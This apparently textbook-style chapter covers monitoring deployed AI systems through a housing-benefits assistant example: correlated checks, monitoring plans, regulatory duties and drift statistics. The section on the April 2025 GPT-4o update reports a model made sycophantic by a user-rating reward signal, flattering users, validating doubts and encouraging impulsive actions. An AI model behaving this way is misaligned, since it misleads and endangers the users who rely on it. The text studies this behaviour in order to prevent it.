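Suppose the office adds a second model that checks the assistant's eligibility answers against the benefit rules before tenants see them. The recognition software misses 10% of the questions that lead to harmful errors, and the second model misses 10% of the wrong answers. If their misses are independent, only 1% of the harmful errors get past both. Between one and two of the 160 harmful eligibility errors a week would then reach tenants, leaving aside the caseworkers' own mistakes.

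The multiplication is valid only if the two checks fail independently. The general rule is

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

and the last term can be much larger than 10%. Say that a tenth of the questions are hard because tenants describe their situation without naming a benefit. Each check misses 82% of the hard cases and 2% of the others, which comes to 10% overall. Even if the checks fail independently within each group, the share that gets past both is

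0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.82² ≈ 6.8%

That is about 11 errors a week. If both checks failed on exactly the same questions, the second would catch no additional errors and 16 errors a week would get through.

Both checks may miss the same errors because the questions are hard, because the checks run on the same supplier's model, or because they use the same outdated copy of the benefit rules. To measure the overlap, the office can run both checks on the same 200 known errors. About 2 should get past both if the checks fail independently, and about 14 if they overlap as much as in the example above. A calculator that applies the official rules would be a better second check than another language model if its rules are up to date and tenants enter their details correctly.

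### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Release tests can share a weakness in the same way, as happened with an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update made the model markedly more *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of what went wrong. That account attributed the sycophancy to giving too much weight to short-term feedback.

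OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave more detail on 2 May. The company had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A reward signal is a score used in training to favour some replies over others. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

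Before release, OpenAI's offline tests, which use prepared prompts, generally looked good. So did the A/B tests, in which a small share of users got the new version and OpenAI compared their ratings and behaviour with those of other users. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's guidelines for its models discouraged it. The A/B tests were also poorly suited to catching it, because they checked whether users liked the replies, and training had already pushed the model towards replies that users liked.

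According to OpenAI, some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) describe a clearer warning in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found this version, known internally as HH, too eager to prolong conversations and validate users. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. But users preferred HH and were more likely to return to it daily.

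OpenAI released the update because of positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call". The testers' vague unease was a strong reason to wait and measure, though not much reason to abandon the update for good. The old version still worked, and a test for sycophancy was feasible, since Anthropic had built one in 2022.

OpenAI withdrew the update quickly. It started the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. By Sunday it had concluded that the model's behaviour was unacceptable, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. A full rollback began on Monday and took about 24 hours. But the restored version, from late March, had a similar problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had described "the last couple of" updates as too sycophantic,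 which included the March version.

OpenAI then changed its release rules so that problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, can block a launch even when the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B tests look good. The company also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and in some cases let volunteers try a model early. It promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

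### Whether the new rules worked

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) reports a sycophancy score of 0.145 for GPT-4o and 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model (lower is better). In early A/B tests, sycophantic replies were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal in training. If the same kind of grader produced both the reward and the test score, any sycophancy it failed to detect in training would also have gone undetected in the test.

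Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Common Sense Media and Stanford psychiatrists judged GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns over long conversations. In October 2025, OpenAI said that work with more than 170 mental health experts had cut the share of unsatisfactory responses by 65% to 80%.

The commercial pressure continued. Some users complained that GPT-5 was cold, and OpenAI made it warmer within days. OpenAI said its internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy, but Futurism's *Leave 4o Alone* pointed out that the company had not explained how praising users' questions differs from sycophancy. That October, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users and shared a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

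In August 2026, OpenAI again had to weigh one unfavourable test against better results from real users. In difficult simulated conversations about self-harm, the share of replies that broke OpenAI's policy rose from 3.3% with the previous model to 9.9% with the updated GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) calls this worsening statistically significant but reports no increase in undesirable responses in online experiments. The company released the model and promised to investigate the mismatch. This decision was easier to defend than the one in 2025 because the online experiments measured the harm itself, not only what users liked. But an online experiment needs a great many conversations to detect a rise in something as rare as dangerous replies about self-harm.

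Sycophancy remains common. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) examined 102 models from 17 companies, including those behind the leading chat products in September 2026. Every model gave users more considerations for their initial leaning than against it, and sycophancy showed no upward trend over time.

Reducing sycophancy can make a model too cold. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight models with and without an instruction to prioritise accuracy. The instruction made every model less sycophantic, but in conversations that tested for coldness, GPT-6 Astra's failure rate rose from 0.9% to 15.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 0.9% to 25.5%. About half of the new failures across the models were severe. The instruction would have passed a release rule that covered only sycophancy.

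The new rule was meant to make OpenAI hold back a model its testers disliked, even if the model was popular, but none of these results shows whether the company would now do so. Georgetown Law (2025) called for independent evaluation and public disclosure of companies' measures against sycophancy.

### Fixed limits or case-by-case judgement

Supporters of fixed numerical limits point to older industries. In US aviation, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. The UK's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and below one in a million as broadly acceptable. Such limits let outsiders compare companies. Because they are set before the product exists, they also make it harder for managers to talk themselves into releasing it.

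Confirming the aviation figure directly would take about three billion flight-hours without a single such failure, by the rule of thumb for trials without failures. Engineers therefore have to infer it from the failure rates of components and how far those components fail independently. AI developers rarely have comparable data and mostly use capability thresholds instead, which require particular safeguards once a model can do certain things. These thresholds are easier to test, but Ziosi and colleagues note that they measure what a model can do, not how likely it is to hurt anyone.

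Opponents also argue that a numerical limit looks more precise than the evidence behind it, and that some harms, such as discrimination and violations of human rights, are hard to express as a rate. A limit can also be gamed. The housing office could get below 1% by counting a wrong answer as harmful only if the tenant complains. Case-by-case judgement can take account of such tricks, benefits, and a tester's sense that something is wrong. Its weakness is that the people judging usually know which answer their employer wants.

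GPT-4o supports both sides, because the testers' judgement was better than the metrics, but OpenAI had no limit on sycophancy that could have stopped the launch. For a harm as frequent and easy to count as the housing office's, the two approaches can work together if judgement can block a release but not override the limit. The director may not release an assistant that exceeds the 1% limit, however good the reasons sound, while the head of complaints may refuse one that meets it.

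## Writing the monitoring plan

The office claimed in its safety case that staff would notice if the assistant got worse, but the only evidence was a monitoring plan that nobody had tried. Such plans often include a commitment to "monitor performance and review it regularly". A caseworker reading that wouldn't know which figure to check or what to do if it looked bad.

### The parts of a plan

For everything it monitors, the office must decide what to measure, where the data come from, who checks the figure and how often, what to compare it with, which value triggers action, and who must then do what.

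The data source should be chosen as carefully as the measure. The office can count wrong answers from complaints or from a blind check of a random sample of replies, and the two counts will differ widely because tenants can complain only about errors they have discovered. Sources can also fail. If a software update stops the log, the weekly error count drops to zero, so the plan should treat missing data like a bad result.

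How often to check depends on how fast harm can build up. If the transfer to caseworkers broke completely, harmful errors would rise from 74 to 200 a week. With monthly checks, more than 500 extra tenants could get a harmful answer before anyone noticed. An automatic daily count of transferred questions takes almost no work and would reveal the fault within a day. Other checks should be run after specific events, such as the release of a new version of the supplier's model or the change in benefit rates in January.

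The checkers should keep to the method of the release test, or the error rate may fall without any change in the assistant.

If the analyst who counts errors can't switch off the assistant, the plan needs to name a manager who can beside the trigger, along with a deputy for when the manager is on leave. Choosing a trigger value that is rarely reached by chance requires separate statistical methods.

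### Ten complaints out of how many?

Every count in the plan needs a denominator, such as the number of questions asked. If tenants made ten complaints in both March and April but asked 40,000 questions in March and 20,000 in April, the complaint rate doubled from 0.25 to 0.5 per 1,000 questions.

The choice of denominator matters too. In January, tenants might ask 4,000 questions a week about eligibility instead of 2,000, along with the usual 8,000 about other things. If the software and the caseworkers perform as before, harmful errors rise from 74 to 108 a week and the overall error rate rises from 0.74% to 0.9%, but the rate among eligibility questions stays at 1.7%. The office needs that separate rate to see that the mix of questions has changed and performance hasn't worsened. It also needs the number of errors, because 34 more tenants a week now have a claim that somebody may have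 to repair.

Interpreting complaint counts requires a second denominator, the number of people who had reason to complain, which the office rarely knows. Suppose 100 tenants get a harmful answer and one in ten complains. If the office moves the complaint form to a page few people find, and only one in twenty complains, complaints fall by half while the harm stays the same. Participants in workshops held by Rao and colleagues warned that people tend to ignore automatic surveys, or answer them only when unhappy. Complaints are therefore a poor measure of how often harm occurs, but they are much better for discovering a new kind of harm, because a single complaint can be enough.

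A drop in the denominator can be a warning. If tenants over 70 used to ask 800 questions a week and now ask 300, their error rate may look excellent, but the office doesn't know why they are asking 500 fewer questions.

### A plan on one page

The first half of the housing office's plan checks whether each mitigation still works.

| Measure | Source | How often, and who | Compare with | Trigger | Action |
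|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of questions that go to caseworkers | System log | Daily, with an automatic alert to the duty officer | 18% | Under 14% on any day, or no data | The service manager takes the assistant offline |
| Harmful errors, transferred questions included | Blind check of 300 random replies | Weekly, caseworkers from another team | The 1% limit | 12 errors in the last 1,200 replies; 18 errors | At 12, the checkers double the sample. At 18, the service manager takes the assistant offline |
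| Transferred questions with a reply within one working day | Case system | Daily, team leader | 95% | Under 95% for a week; under 80% for two weeks | First the team leader brings in staff from other work, then the service manager takes the assistant offline |
| Tenants who open the official rules after an answer | Web statistics | Monthly, web editor | The share in the first month | Half that share | The web editor redesigns the banner and repeats the test |
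| Known errors that the office has repaired | Complaints register | Monthly, head of complaints | 80% | Under 50% | The director decides whether to keep the assistant |

The 18% in the first row comes from assuming that a fifth of all questions concern eligibility and that the software finds 90% of them. At 14%, the software would be finding only about 70% of these questions, too few to meet the 1% limit. The share is available every day, but it is only a rough guide because mistaken transfers can offset missed ones. The 50% in the last row is the point at which the assistant stops being better than the telephone desk, if both mislead 1% of tenants and the desk can repair half of its errors.

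The second half looks for effects that are not on the list of harms.

| Measure | Source | How often, and who | Compare with | Trigger | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone calls on each subject, per 1,000 tenants | Telephone log | Monthly, analyst | The same month last year | A change of 30% | The analyst looks for the cause and reports within two weeks |
| Applications for each benefit, per 1,000 tenants | Claims database, by district and language | Monthly, analyst | Last year, and a neighbouring city | A fall of 15% | The analyst looks for the cause and reports within two weeks |
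| Anything odd in 50 whole conversations | Random sample of logs, without names | Weekly, a caseworker and a tenants' representative | The list of harms | One effect not on the list | The head of complaints opens a case within two days |
| New kinds of complaint, per 10,000 questions | Complaints register and local advice centres | Weekly, complaints team | The list of harms | One complaint about an effect not on the list | The head of complaints opens a case within two days |
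| What became of 40 tenants who learned from a reply that they don't qualify | Telephone calls eight weeks later, with consent | Monthly, complaints team | The tenants' files | One loss not on the list | The head of complaints opens a case within two days |

These triggers start an investigation rather than a shutdown because most of the changes will have harmless causes. For example, calls about broken heating fall in a mild winter. But they would also fall if tenants had started reporting faults to the assistant and it had no way to pass them on, so someone has to find out which happened.

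The plan takes about 23 hours a week. Checking 300 replies at three minutes each takes 15 hours, reading 50 conversations takes about five, and the telephone calls average two or three. This is manageable next to the 150 hours that caseworkers spend on transferred questions, but a busy office will drop this work first. The director should therefore see a monthly list of skipped checks.

The office can also try out the plan before relying on it. To see whether the duty officer gets the alert, staff could disable the transfer on a copy of the system that tenants can't reach. They could also plant ten known errors in the weekly sample, as in the test of staff who review drafts. If the checkers find only six, the true error rate is probably well above the one they report.

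### What practitioners told NIST

The housing office has an unusually easy task because it can compare every answer with written benefit rules. NIST AI 800-4, the March 2026 report by Rao and colleagues, covers AI monitoring more broadly. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops in April and May 2025, with about 200 outside experts and specialists from more than ten federal agencies, and reviewed 87 papers. Two reviewers then sorted the material into six categories of monitoring.

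| Category | Question | Example from the housing office |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Wrong deadlines in the weekly sample |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Hours offline, seconds per reply |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and of high quality? | Tenants who believe that a caseworker wrote the assistant's answer |
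| Security | Is it safe from attack and misuse? | Attempts to extract another tenant's details |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws and rules? | Logs that staff should have deleted |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Fewer people across the city claiming what they are owed |

The categories are useful for finding gaps in a draft. For example, the housing office's page has nothing on security, which would be a serious omission if the assistant could open tenants' files.

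Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the paper excerpts, and security made up a smaller share. Rao and colleagues think this could mean that researchers have neglected human factors. People mostly wanted to know how to measure functionality, whereas for compliance they were less sure what to measure.

#### Outputs and consequences

Rao and colleagues separate two kinds of surprise that monitoring should catch. The first is an unforeseen output, an answer that never appeared in testing, which the office can find by repeatedly sampling replies. The second is an unexpected consequence of putting a system into a new setting, which may not show up in the replies. For example, tenants might stop phoning about broken heating even though every answer in the log is correct. The office would miss this if it sampled only replies, so the second half of its plan includes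 telephone calls and applications.

The report offers little help with finding either kind, because it was meant to collect problems. Its participants repeatedly asked for guidance on methods such as field studies and incident monitoring. One said it was unclear what to do after detecting an anomaly.

#### Obstacles

Organisations have no trusted standard for choosing methods or tools, and many lack reliable correct answers to check a system's outputs against. Those answers may arrive late, cost too much or not exist. For example, a company whose assistant drafts marketing plans has nothing like the benefit rules to check them against.

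Incentives often discourage monitoring. Participants described pressure to release quickly, customers who wouldn't pay extra for monitoring, and few rewards for reporting incidents. One complained that an organisation could take months to approve even a field study exempt from the usual rules on human-subjects research. Human review is expensive, and qualified staff are hard to find. A participant warned that organisations without enough AI experts could end up with "blind spots and overconfidence".

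The report also leaves open who should monitor. Participants asked, without reaching agreement, who is responsible for fixing problems found through monitoring, who has the power to act on them, how outside testers could have a lasting role instead of one-off access, and how to spare users the work of checking answers.

This is good evidence of what troubles people who do the work, but not of how common each problem is. The organisers invited the participants to the two smaller workshops, and for all three workshops they worked from notes rather than recordings. They also stopped adding papers in June 2025, so the report leaves out research from the following nine months.

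### Who can see what

The question of who should monitor is easier to answer after asking what each party is able to see.

| Party | Can usually see | Usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| The model's developer | Conversations from many customers, unless a contract keeps them private | The city's benefit rules, and what a tenant did after reading the answer |
| The housing office | Applications, decisions, appeals, and any logs it keeps | Applications that nobody made, and changes inside the supplier's model |
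| Tenants and their advisers | Lost money and missed deadlines | Whether the answer was wrong, and whether other people got the same one |

A harm can go unnoticed by all three. Suppose the recognition software misses the question from the tenant with the adult son, and the assistant wrongly tells her she can't claim the rent allowance. The developer sees a polite conversation that ends with the tenant saying thank you. The office has no application from her, so it has no decision to review. The tenant knows she is short of money, but she believes the answer and sees no reason to complain.

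The problem may not show up in the office's statistics either. Suppose 800 tenants a month get a "no" about this allowance, and 40 of them should have got a "yes". If all 40 would otherwise have applied, applications fall from 600 a month to 560. That drop of about 7% could also happen in a quiet month, and it is well below the plan's 15% trigger. But if staff phone 40 of the 800 and go through the rules with them, they should find about two who were entitled to the money. Two cases are enough to start a search of the logs for the same answer.

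Incident registers can miss harms in a similar way. Rao and colleagues report the concern that a harm spread across thousands of people may be impossible to observe in any one of them. If the assistant makes every tenant a little less likely to apply, no individual case will look like an incident, and the effect will be visible only in the rate of applications.

#### What privacy rules out

To phone those tenants, the office has to know who they are, and many people ask about benefits online because they don't have to give a name. Removing names from the logs protects people less than it seems to, because timestamps and other details can still identify them. In a small town, a question about three children, a wheelchair and an eviction in May may fit only one family. Automatic filters for personal data also miss much sensitive information. Summaries of many conversations protect people better,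 but they hide the single odd case the office is looking for.

Privacy also limits what the parties can tell each other. According to Rao and colleagues, the law may forbid companies from sharing, without consent, logs that contain personal data, and a developer's promises to business customers may also prevent sharing. Developers often don't know how customers use their models unless the customers tell them. No one in charge can see some uses, such as a caseworker's questions to a chatbot on a private account.

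Deleting logs early protects tenants' privacy but destroys evidence. If the office deletes conversations after 30 days and takes eight weeks to decide a claim, the record of a bad answer is gone before the tenant learns that it was bad. Keeping everything for six months would mean storing about 260,000 questions, many about debt, illness or divorce. The office could keep a random 5% for six months and delete the rest after 30 days. That sample is enough for studying trends, but it would include only about four of the 74 harmful errors a week, and the office could not trace the others after 30 days.

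For individual cases, it is better to let each tenant download the conversation with a reference number, so that she has the evidence she may need later. The office can ask on the same page whether it may phone her in eight weeks. The calls will reach only tenants who agree to them, so, as in a pilot with volunteers, the results won't be a reliable estimate for all tenants.

The work could be divided according to what each party can see. The office should check answers and follow up claims, because it knows the rules and holds the files. The supplier should announce every change to the model in advance and pass on faults that other customers report, and the office can require both in the contract. Tenants' advice centres see the consequences first, so they need a named person at the office who replies to them.

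### Duties to monitor

#### The NIST framework

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is voluntary guidance, and several of its items concern harms that nobody listed. As reproduced by myctrl.tools, an online catalogue of such controls, MEASURE 3.1 calls for approaches, personnel and documentation to track "existing, unanticipated, and emergent AI risks" in actual use. MEASURE 3.2 covers risks that have no metric yet. For these, myctrl.tools lists suggestions such as research with users, rewards for reporting faults, and ways to contest faulty outputs.

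Under MANAGE 2.3, organisations should follow procedures for responding to and recovering from a previously unknown risk. Under MANAGE 4.1, they should carry out a monitoring plan that includes input from users, appeals, incident response, and a way to retire the system. NIST's *Manage*, the companion playbook, also recommends monitoring bought-in models independently, and treats sparse documentation and an inconsistent release schedule as warning signs.

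These items are a sound list of headings, but it is easy to claim to meet them. An office could claim to meet MANAGE 4.1 with an email address for complaints and an employee who reads them, since the item doesn't specify a rate to measure, a denominator or a trigger for action. NIST is revising the framework. In July 2025 the White House told it to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, but the monitoring items mention none of these.

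#### Article 72 of the EU AI Act

Article 72 of the EU AI Act legally requires providers of high-risk AI systems to set up a monitoring system proportionate to the risk. They must actively and systematically collect and analyse performance data throughout the AI system's lifetime, partly from the organisations that use it. Where relevant, they must also analyse how it interacts with other AI systems. The current text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72* makes the monitoring plan part of the technical documentation.

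The data is meant to let the provider evaluate whether the system still complies with the Act's requirements. Article 72 doesn't mention unforeseen effects, but Article 9 requires providers to use the monitoring data to evaluate other risks that may arise. A provider who reads only Article 72 could write the first half of the housing office's plan but omit the second half, which covers unforeseen effects.

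The EU changed the timetable in July 2026 with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026). The requirements for high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as deciding on welfare benefits, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A system already in use before the relevant date normally has to comply only if its design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design does not change.

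On a plain reading, the duty to monitor in Article 72 already applies. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) notes that the Act's general application date remained 2 August 2026. The amending law postpones only parts of Chapter III, and Article 72 is in Chapter IX. But the postponed parts include the rules that define a high-risk system and the requirements that monitoring is supposed to check, so the duty can have little practical effect before December 2027.

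The amending law also removed the European Commission's power to prescribe a common template for the monitoring plan. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the first requirements apply. The Official Journal of the European Union gives as a reason that providers need flexibility to tailor monitoring to their own organisation. That is reasonable, since a welfare algorithm and a medical scanner need different measures. But outsiders will find it harder to compare plans, and a provider who waits for the template will have little time to collect baseline data.

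#### The US federal memorandum

The White House budget office's memorandum M-25-21, from April 2025, addresses unexpected outcomes more directly. It covers "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. It presumes that many systems controlling access to federal benefits or public housing qualify. Agencies must design their monitoring to detect unforeseen circumstances, as well as changes in the system, its data and the setting in which people use it. They must also have humans review the system periodically, where feasible. An agency that can't comply must stop using the AI unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver.

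The memorandum exempts pilots of limited scale and duration if the chief AI officer certifies them and, where possible, people can choose whether to take part. It doesn't set a maximum length for a pilot.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply. FedScoop, a government technology news site, contacted 28 of them for its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the required fields for 90 high-impact uses in its public inventory, and had retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory listed the monitoring protocols as still in development. Several departments, including Homeland Security, Justice and Commerce (NIST's parent department), had published no update.

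Other agencies reclassified some of their tools. According to FedScoop, the Department of Energy relabelled two deployed tools, including Microsoft's Copilot, as not high-impact, which exempted them from the requirements. This may have been correct, since a general office assistant seldom decides anything about a person's rights, but the department no longer has to look for cases where it does.

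## Detecting when a measured harm gets worse

Under the housing office's plan, the assistant goes offline when the last 1,200 replies include 18 harmful errors. If the true error rate is the forecast 0.74%, about one four-week window in 200 will reach that number by chance. If the rate has risen to 2%, about nine in ten windows will reach it. An office that sets its trigger without calculating these probabilities may repeatedly switch off a sound service or leave a failing one running.

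### What drift is

An assistant can get worse even if nobody changes it. In *input drift*, the mix of questions changes, as when more tenants ask about eligibility in January, but the right answer to each question stays the same. In *concept drift*, the right answers change, as when the city extends the appeal period from 14 to 21 days. An assistant that still gives the old deadline may discourage a tenant who asks on day 16 from appealing. If *x* is the question and *y* the correct answer, input drift is a change in P(*x*) and concept drift is a change in P(*y* | *x*). Both can happen at once, as when a new benefit brings new questions and changes the rules for old ones.

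Rao and colleagues list detecting drift among the open challenges in monitoring. It is difficult partly because much drift is harmless. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) trained a model on clean images of handwritten digits, then tested it on images distorted in several ways. Only moving the digits raised the error rate consistently beyond the researchers' tolerance, although this was arguably the mildest distortion to a human eye. The office should therefore count errors wherever it can. Changes in the questions are still worth watching, because software can measure them daily at almost no cost.

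### Comparing the questions

The *population stability index* (PSI) compares the shares of different categories in two periods:

PSI = Σ (*a*ᵢ − *e*ᵢ) × ln(*a*ᵢ / *e*ᵢ)

Here *e*ᵢ is the share of category *i* in the baseline period and *a*ᵢ is its share now. A common rule of thumb is that a PSI below 0.1 means little change and one above 0.25 means a large change. In the January example, the share of eligibility questions rises from 20% to 33%, which gives a PSI of about 0.09. That counts as little change, yet harmful errors rise from 74 to 108 a week. When the appeal period changes, the PSI may stay the same, because tenants still ask the same questions.

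*Two-sample tests* use the amount of data to estimate how often a difference as large as the one observed would occur by chance if nothing had changed. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does this for a single number, such as the length of a question. For every length, it compares the share of questions up to that length in the two samples, and takes the largest gap. With *n* questions in each sample, a gap above about 1.36 × √(2/*n*) is significant at the 5% level. This threshold is about 10 percentage points for 400 questions per sample and 2 points for 10,000. With a full week's log, the test will therefore flag even a slight increase in question length that harms nobody.

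To compare whole questions, software can turn each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A test called *maximum mean discrepancy* then compares how similar questions are within each sample with how similar they are between the two samples. The test can detect a new topic that has no category yet, but the result depends on the choice of similarity measure. Like the PSI, it can't detect a new appeal period.

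### Counting the errors

Suppose the office checks 400 random replies a week, 100 more than in its plan, and the true error rate is 1%. The checkers will find four errors in an average week. If the alarm goes off at nine or more, the chance of a false alarm in any week is

P(*X* ≥ 9) = 1 − Σₖ₌₀⁸ e⁻⁴ 4ᵏ / *k*! ≈ 2.1%

or about once in 47 weeks. If the error rate doubles to 2%, the checkers will find eight errors in an average week, and the alarm has about a 41% chance of going off each week. It takes two and a half weeks on average, during which about 250 more tenants than usual get a harmful answer. There is a one in eight chance that the alarm will still be silent after four weeks.

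This rule forgets each week's result as soon as the next week starts. A *cumulative-sum chart* (CUSUM) adds up the excess instead:

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − *k*)

Each week, the office adds the number of errors *x*ₜ to the running total *S* and subtracts an allowance *k*, which lies between the acceptable count and the unacceptable one. The total never falls below zero, and the alarm goes off when it reaches a limit *h*. For example, if *k* = 5, *h* = 6 and the checkers find 5, 7, 8 and 7 errors in four successive weeks, the weekly totals are 0, 2, 5 and 7. The alarm goes off in the fourth week, whereas the weekly rule would not have raised an alarm in any of the four.

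| Rule | Weeks between false alarms at 1% | Weeks to catch 1.5% | Weeks to catch 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine or more errors in a week | 47 | 6.5 | 2.5 |
| CUSUM with *k* = 5 and *h* = 6 | 67 | 5.8 | 2.6 |

All the figures are averages. The CUSUM raises fewer false alarms and catches small increases a little better, but with four expected errors a week, no rule can be both quick and reliable. To do much better, the office would have to check more replies.

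#### Tests that stay valid at every look

As in the pilot, running an ordinary significance test repeatedly makes a false alarm much more likely. A *sequential test* limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often the office checks.

For simple right-or-wrong errors, the office could distinguish an error rate of 2% from one of 1% by keeping a score that starts at 1 and sets off an alarm at 20. Each wrong reply multiplies the score by 2 (2% divided by 1%), and each correct reply multiplies it by 0.98/0.99. If the true rate is 1% or less, the score doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20. A week with eight errors in 400 replies multiplies the score by 4.8, so two such weeks raise it from 1 to about 23 and set off the alarm. A week with four errors in 400 replies multiplies it by about 0.29.

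Podkopaev and Ramdas extend the idea to systems whose original error rate is uncertain. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Before release, calculate an upper bound *U* on the system's error rate from checked cases.
2. After release, calculate a lower bound *L*ₜ on the average error rate so far, and update it whenever new checked cases arrive.
3. Raise the alarm if *L*ₜ > *U* + ε, where ε is the increase that the organisation is willing to tolerate.

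The lower bound must hold at all times simultaneously, so it is more conservative than an ordinary confidence limit. If the upper bound has at most a 2.5% chance of being wrong, and the lower bound has at most a 2.5% chance of ever being wrong, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. The procedure works even if the checked cases arrive late and in batches.

The choice of bound makes a big difference when errors are rare. For 23 errors in 2,300 replies, Hoeffding's inequality, the simplest formula, gives a 95% upper bound of about 3.6%, so the office's error rate could more than triple without triggering an alarm. A bound designed for counts of errors gives about 1.4%.

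The procedure's main weakness is that earlier good weeks can hide a recent rise. For example, forty weeks at 1% followed by ten weeks at 2% give an average of only 1.2%. The multiplied score has the same problem, because it keeps shrinking in good weeks. One remedy is to start a new test at every point in time and act on the first alarm from any of them. This replaces the lifetime limit on false alarms with a weaker guarantee, a minimum average time between them. A CUSUM limits this problem in a similar way, because its total can't fall below zero. The office would do better with a sequential test for the first few weeks after a release and a CUSUM for the years that follow.

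#### Many measures at once

An office that tests 20 independent measures every week at the 5% level will get at least one false alarm in about 64% of weeks (1 − 0.95²⁰), and staff will soon stop taking the alarms seriously.

The simplest correction divides the 5% equally among the 20 measures, or 0.25% each. But if the weekly error count is one of them, its trigger rises from nine errors to 12, and the chance of catching a doubling in a given week falls from 41% to 11%. It is usually better to reserve strict triggers for the few measures whose alarms can shut the system down. The others can raise false alarms more often if an alarm only makes an analyst look for the cause, as in the second half of the office's plan.

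### Late or missing answers

The office can count errors only if somebody knows which replies were wrong. Its checkers can check a reply in about three minutes by looking up the benefit rules. If the office instead waited eight weeks for decisions on claims and the error rate doubled, about 800 extra tenants would get a harmful answer before the first evidence arrived.

Many organisations have to wait for outcomes before they can tell whether a harm has got worse. A hospital that predicts which cancer patients will need emergency care within 30 days can't judge a prediction until the 30 days are over. *Ensuring fair, safe, and interpretable artificial intelligence-based prediction tools* describes such a model and distinguishes lagging indicators, which depend on those outcomes, from leading ones, which the hospital can measure at once. A sudden change in the predictions or in the quality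 of the data can warn staff early, but it doesn't show that the predictions are wrong.

Another remedy is to have a second model judge the replies and use a few human checks to correct the judge. Suppose a language model judges the 9,600 replies that nobody has checked this week and marks 3% as harmful. It also judges the 400 that people did check, and marks 2.75% of those, while the people found only 1%. The judge therefore overstates the rate by 1.75 percentage points, and the corrected estimate is

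3% + (1% − 2.75%) = 1.25%

If people check a random sample, the correction removes the judge's bias on average, however bad the judge is. The estimate is also more precise if the judge's answers often match people's. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines this correction with Podkopaev and Ramdas's procedure. The method multiplies both of the judge's percentages by a factor that it keeps adjusting based on past data, so that a judge whose answers rarely match people's has little influence.

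They tried it on a small language model that answered questions from several benchmarks, some of them medical. At each step, the monitor received one question with a true answer and 15 without. The researchers made the questions harder from step 200, and the average error rate passed the permitted level at step 280. Their method raised the alarm at around step 500, compared with around step 530 for the same test using only the true answers. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the alarm came at about step 450 on average. The judge helped, but most of the delay remained, even though the researchers allowed a fairly high chance of a false alarm, 25% in most of their experiments.

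Some methods use no true answers. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) describes one that aims to detect rising error from the inputs alone while controlling false alarms. Zhang and colleagues object that such methods rely on hard-to-check assumptions about how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy. In one of their image tests, a method without true answers never raised an alarm during the period they studied. Even one true answer per step was apparently very valuable.

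An automated judge can also drift if its developer updates the underlying model or someone rewrites its instructions. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) recommends having the judge re-score a fixed set of cases that clinicians have already labelled. Because the replies in those cases stay the same, any change in their scores comes from the judge. Old cases can't show whether the judge still scores current questions well, so clinicians should also review new ones.

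### When a prevented harm looks like a false alarm

Suppose the office adds software that flags conversations in which the assistant may have wrongly discouraged a claim, and a caseworker phones each of those tenants. The software flags 100 conversations a week, and the assistant's answer was wrong in 60 of them. The calls persuade 50 of these 60 tenants to apply in time, so the office's claims records later show only ten losses among the 100 flagged tenants. A manager who looks only at those records may conclude that 90 of the flags were false alarms and drop the software, when only 40 were false alarms and the calls prevented the other 50 losses.

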